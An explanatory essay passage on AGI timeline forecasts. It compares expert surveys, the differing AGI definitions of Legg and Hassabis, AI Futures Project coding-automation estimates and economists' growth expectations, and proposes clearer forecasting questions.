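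The panel's answers about AI's importance by 2040 are the most useful for the economic claim. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity, including a 35% chance that it would be at least as important as agriculture. But their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will exist by 2039 (25% of 80%). This comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but the difference is large. These experts evidently think AI can transform society before it can do everything.

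### Two definitions at one company

Individual experts are harder to compare because they use different definitions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He kept to his 50% estimate in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On November 25, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

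Even the standard for minimal AGI allows few weak spots. Legg proposes giving teams of people full access to the system's workings and months to find a typical mental task it can't do. A system that outperformed most professionals but couldn't remember yesterday's work would probably fail this test.

Hassabis, another co-founder, defines AGI more broadly than Legg but expects it sooner. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying in January that AGI requires all human cognitive abilities, including those of Einstein and Mozart, as well as the physical skill of elite athletes. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October he expected AGI within two to three years, down from five to ten years in December 2025. Legg's figures put full AGI in the early 2030s.

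It is unclear whether Hassabis was still using such a strict definition in October. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, shares Hassabis's January definition but doesn't expect AGI this decade. So people who agree on a definition can disagree about the date by more years than Legg puts between minimal and full AGI.

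Using one definition for all forecasters doesn't solve this. FutureSearch tracks several forecasters under the definition that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but admits that the definition fits some of them only loosely.

### Coding first, everything else later

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, coding agents first become good enough to speed up AI research, AI then reaches human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Co-author Eli Lifland explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo later said that their forecasts were already later than 2027 by the time they published, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last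 technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts each milestone separately. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. For a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, AI must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

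Forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. Kokotajlo's median forecast was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Within about three months they had moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, largely because AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected.

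A simplified version of their model shows why such dates are sensitive. In an update later in 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed that the extra speed programmers get from AI grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log₂((speedup needed − 1) / (speedup now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. With these estimates, the time until an Automated Coder is 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months. If AI currently made programmers only 4% faster, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, it would be about 44 months.

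Forecast dates changed again in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project now expects that in 2027 an AI will be able to do every part of AI research. The new forecasts, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, also include a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

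The first part of the ordering has held up well. AI became extremely useful for programming while it was still unreliable at much other work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) notes that coding and research agents have succeeded while shopping and browsing agents have disappointed. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It admitted that the scenario was wrong about China combining its AI projects by then and about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

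It is still unknown whether general superiority will soon follow. Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, while METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined.

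The table compares how long forecasters expect to wait between a narrower milestone and a broader one.

| Forecast | Narrower milestone | Broader milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 99% of paid tasks | 25 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | eight-hour software tasks | AGI | 20 years |
| Legg, December 2025 | minimal AGI | full AGI | 3–6 years |
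| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | all AI research | all white-collar work | about a year or less |

The milestones differ, and only the one in the first row includes physical work, but these differences probably don't explain all of the variation. The AI Futures Project thinks an AI that excels at research will quickly build the abilities it lacks. People who doubt this have reason to expect a long period in which AI is far better than people at some work and worse at the rest.

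### Economists expect much less growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about three scenarios for AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it is better than people at most mental and physical tasks.

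On average, economists gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. But even in the rapid scenario, they expected annual growth of only 3.5% in 2050, compared with the 2.5% that the median respondent in each group expected overall. One extra percentage point of growth for 20 years would make the economy about 21% larger. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth approaches 10% by 2040.

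Experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. Even if they all knew which scenario would come true, most of their disagreement about the long-run economy would remain. A forecast of when AI reaches a given breadth of ability is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of growth.

The scenarios also can't represent very uneven progress. Karger and colleagues told respondents that AI might advance slowly in some areas and rapidly in others, but still asked them to pick the scenario that fitted best overall. Someone who expected AI to be excellent at mathematics but poor at controlling robots would have to pick a scenario that averaged the two.

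### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Experts have underestimated how soon AI would gain some narrow abilities. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, about three years after the survey, while robots still fail at most household tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the test's questions soon after the survey closed.

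These errors don't show that forecasts for AGI are also too late. Epoch AI compared predictions about AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. So we can't tell from accurate short-term forecasts of test scores who is right about what those scores will lead to. Surveys are good evidence of what experts believe and how wording changes their answers, but weak evidence of when AI will reach a given level.

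### Writing a better question

A forecasting question should list the tasks, or explain how to sample them, and state what share the AI must do and how well. It should also say whether physical work counts. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable*, expects AI to match or beat the best experts in almost every field by the end of 2027. But Lin thinks replacing physical labour will take longer, because companies would have to build billions of robots.

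The rules on what help an AI may use matter just as much. "Unaided" in the 2023 survey excludes human help but leaves it unclear whether one machine may use another. Cost limits can also be too narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's limit covers the cost of running the AI but not of paying people to check its work.

Respondents also need to know what their number means. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute question described three scenarios and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first presented as a probability and later corrected. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert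 AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised even the slowest scenario as close to AGI.

For the task claim, a clearer question might be:

*By the end of 2030, will a commercially available AI system complete at least 80% of a fixed set of 25-hour freelance projects at least as well as a professional? Clients will compare the results without knowing who did the work. The system may use any software and other AI systems. People may spend up to one hour helping with or checking each project, and the total cost must be below the professional's fee.*

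For the economic claim, forecasters could then estimate growth assuming the answer is yes. METR (2025) tried a similar approach in a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict the effects of several hypothetical advances in AI. A question about the strategic claim would also need to specify which AI systems the opponents have.

Researchers could give different versions of the freelance question to randomly chosen groups of forecasters. One version could raise the share of projects from 80% to 99%, and another could remove the hour of human help. If forecasters expected AI to reach the 80% mark in 2030 with the hour of help but only in 2035 without it, their answers would imply that AI needs about five more years of progress to do without that help.
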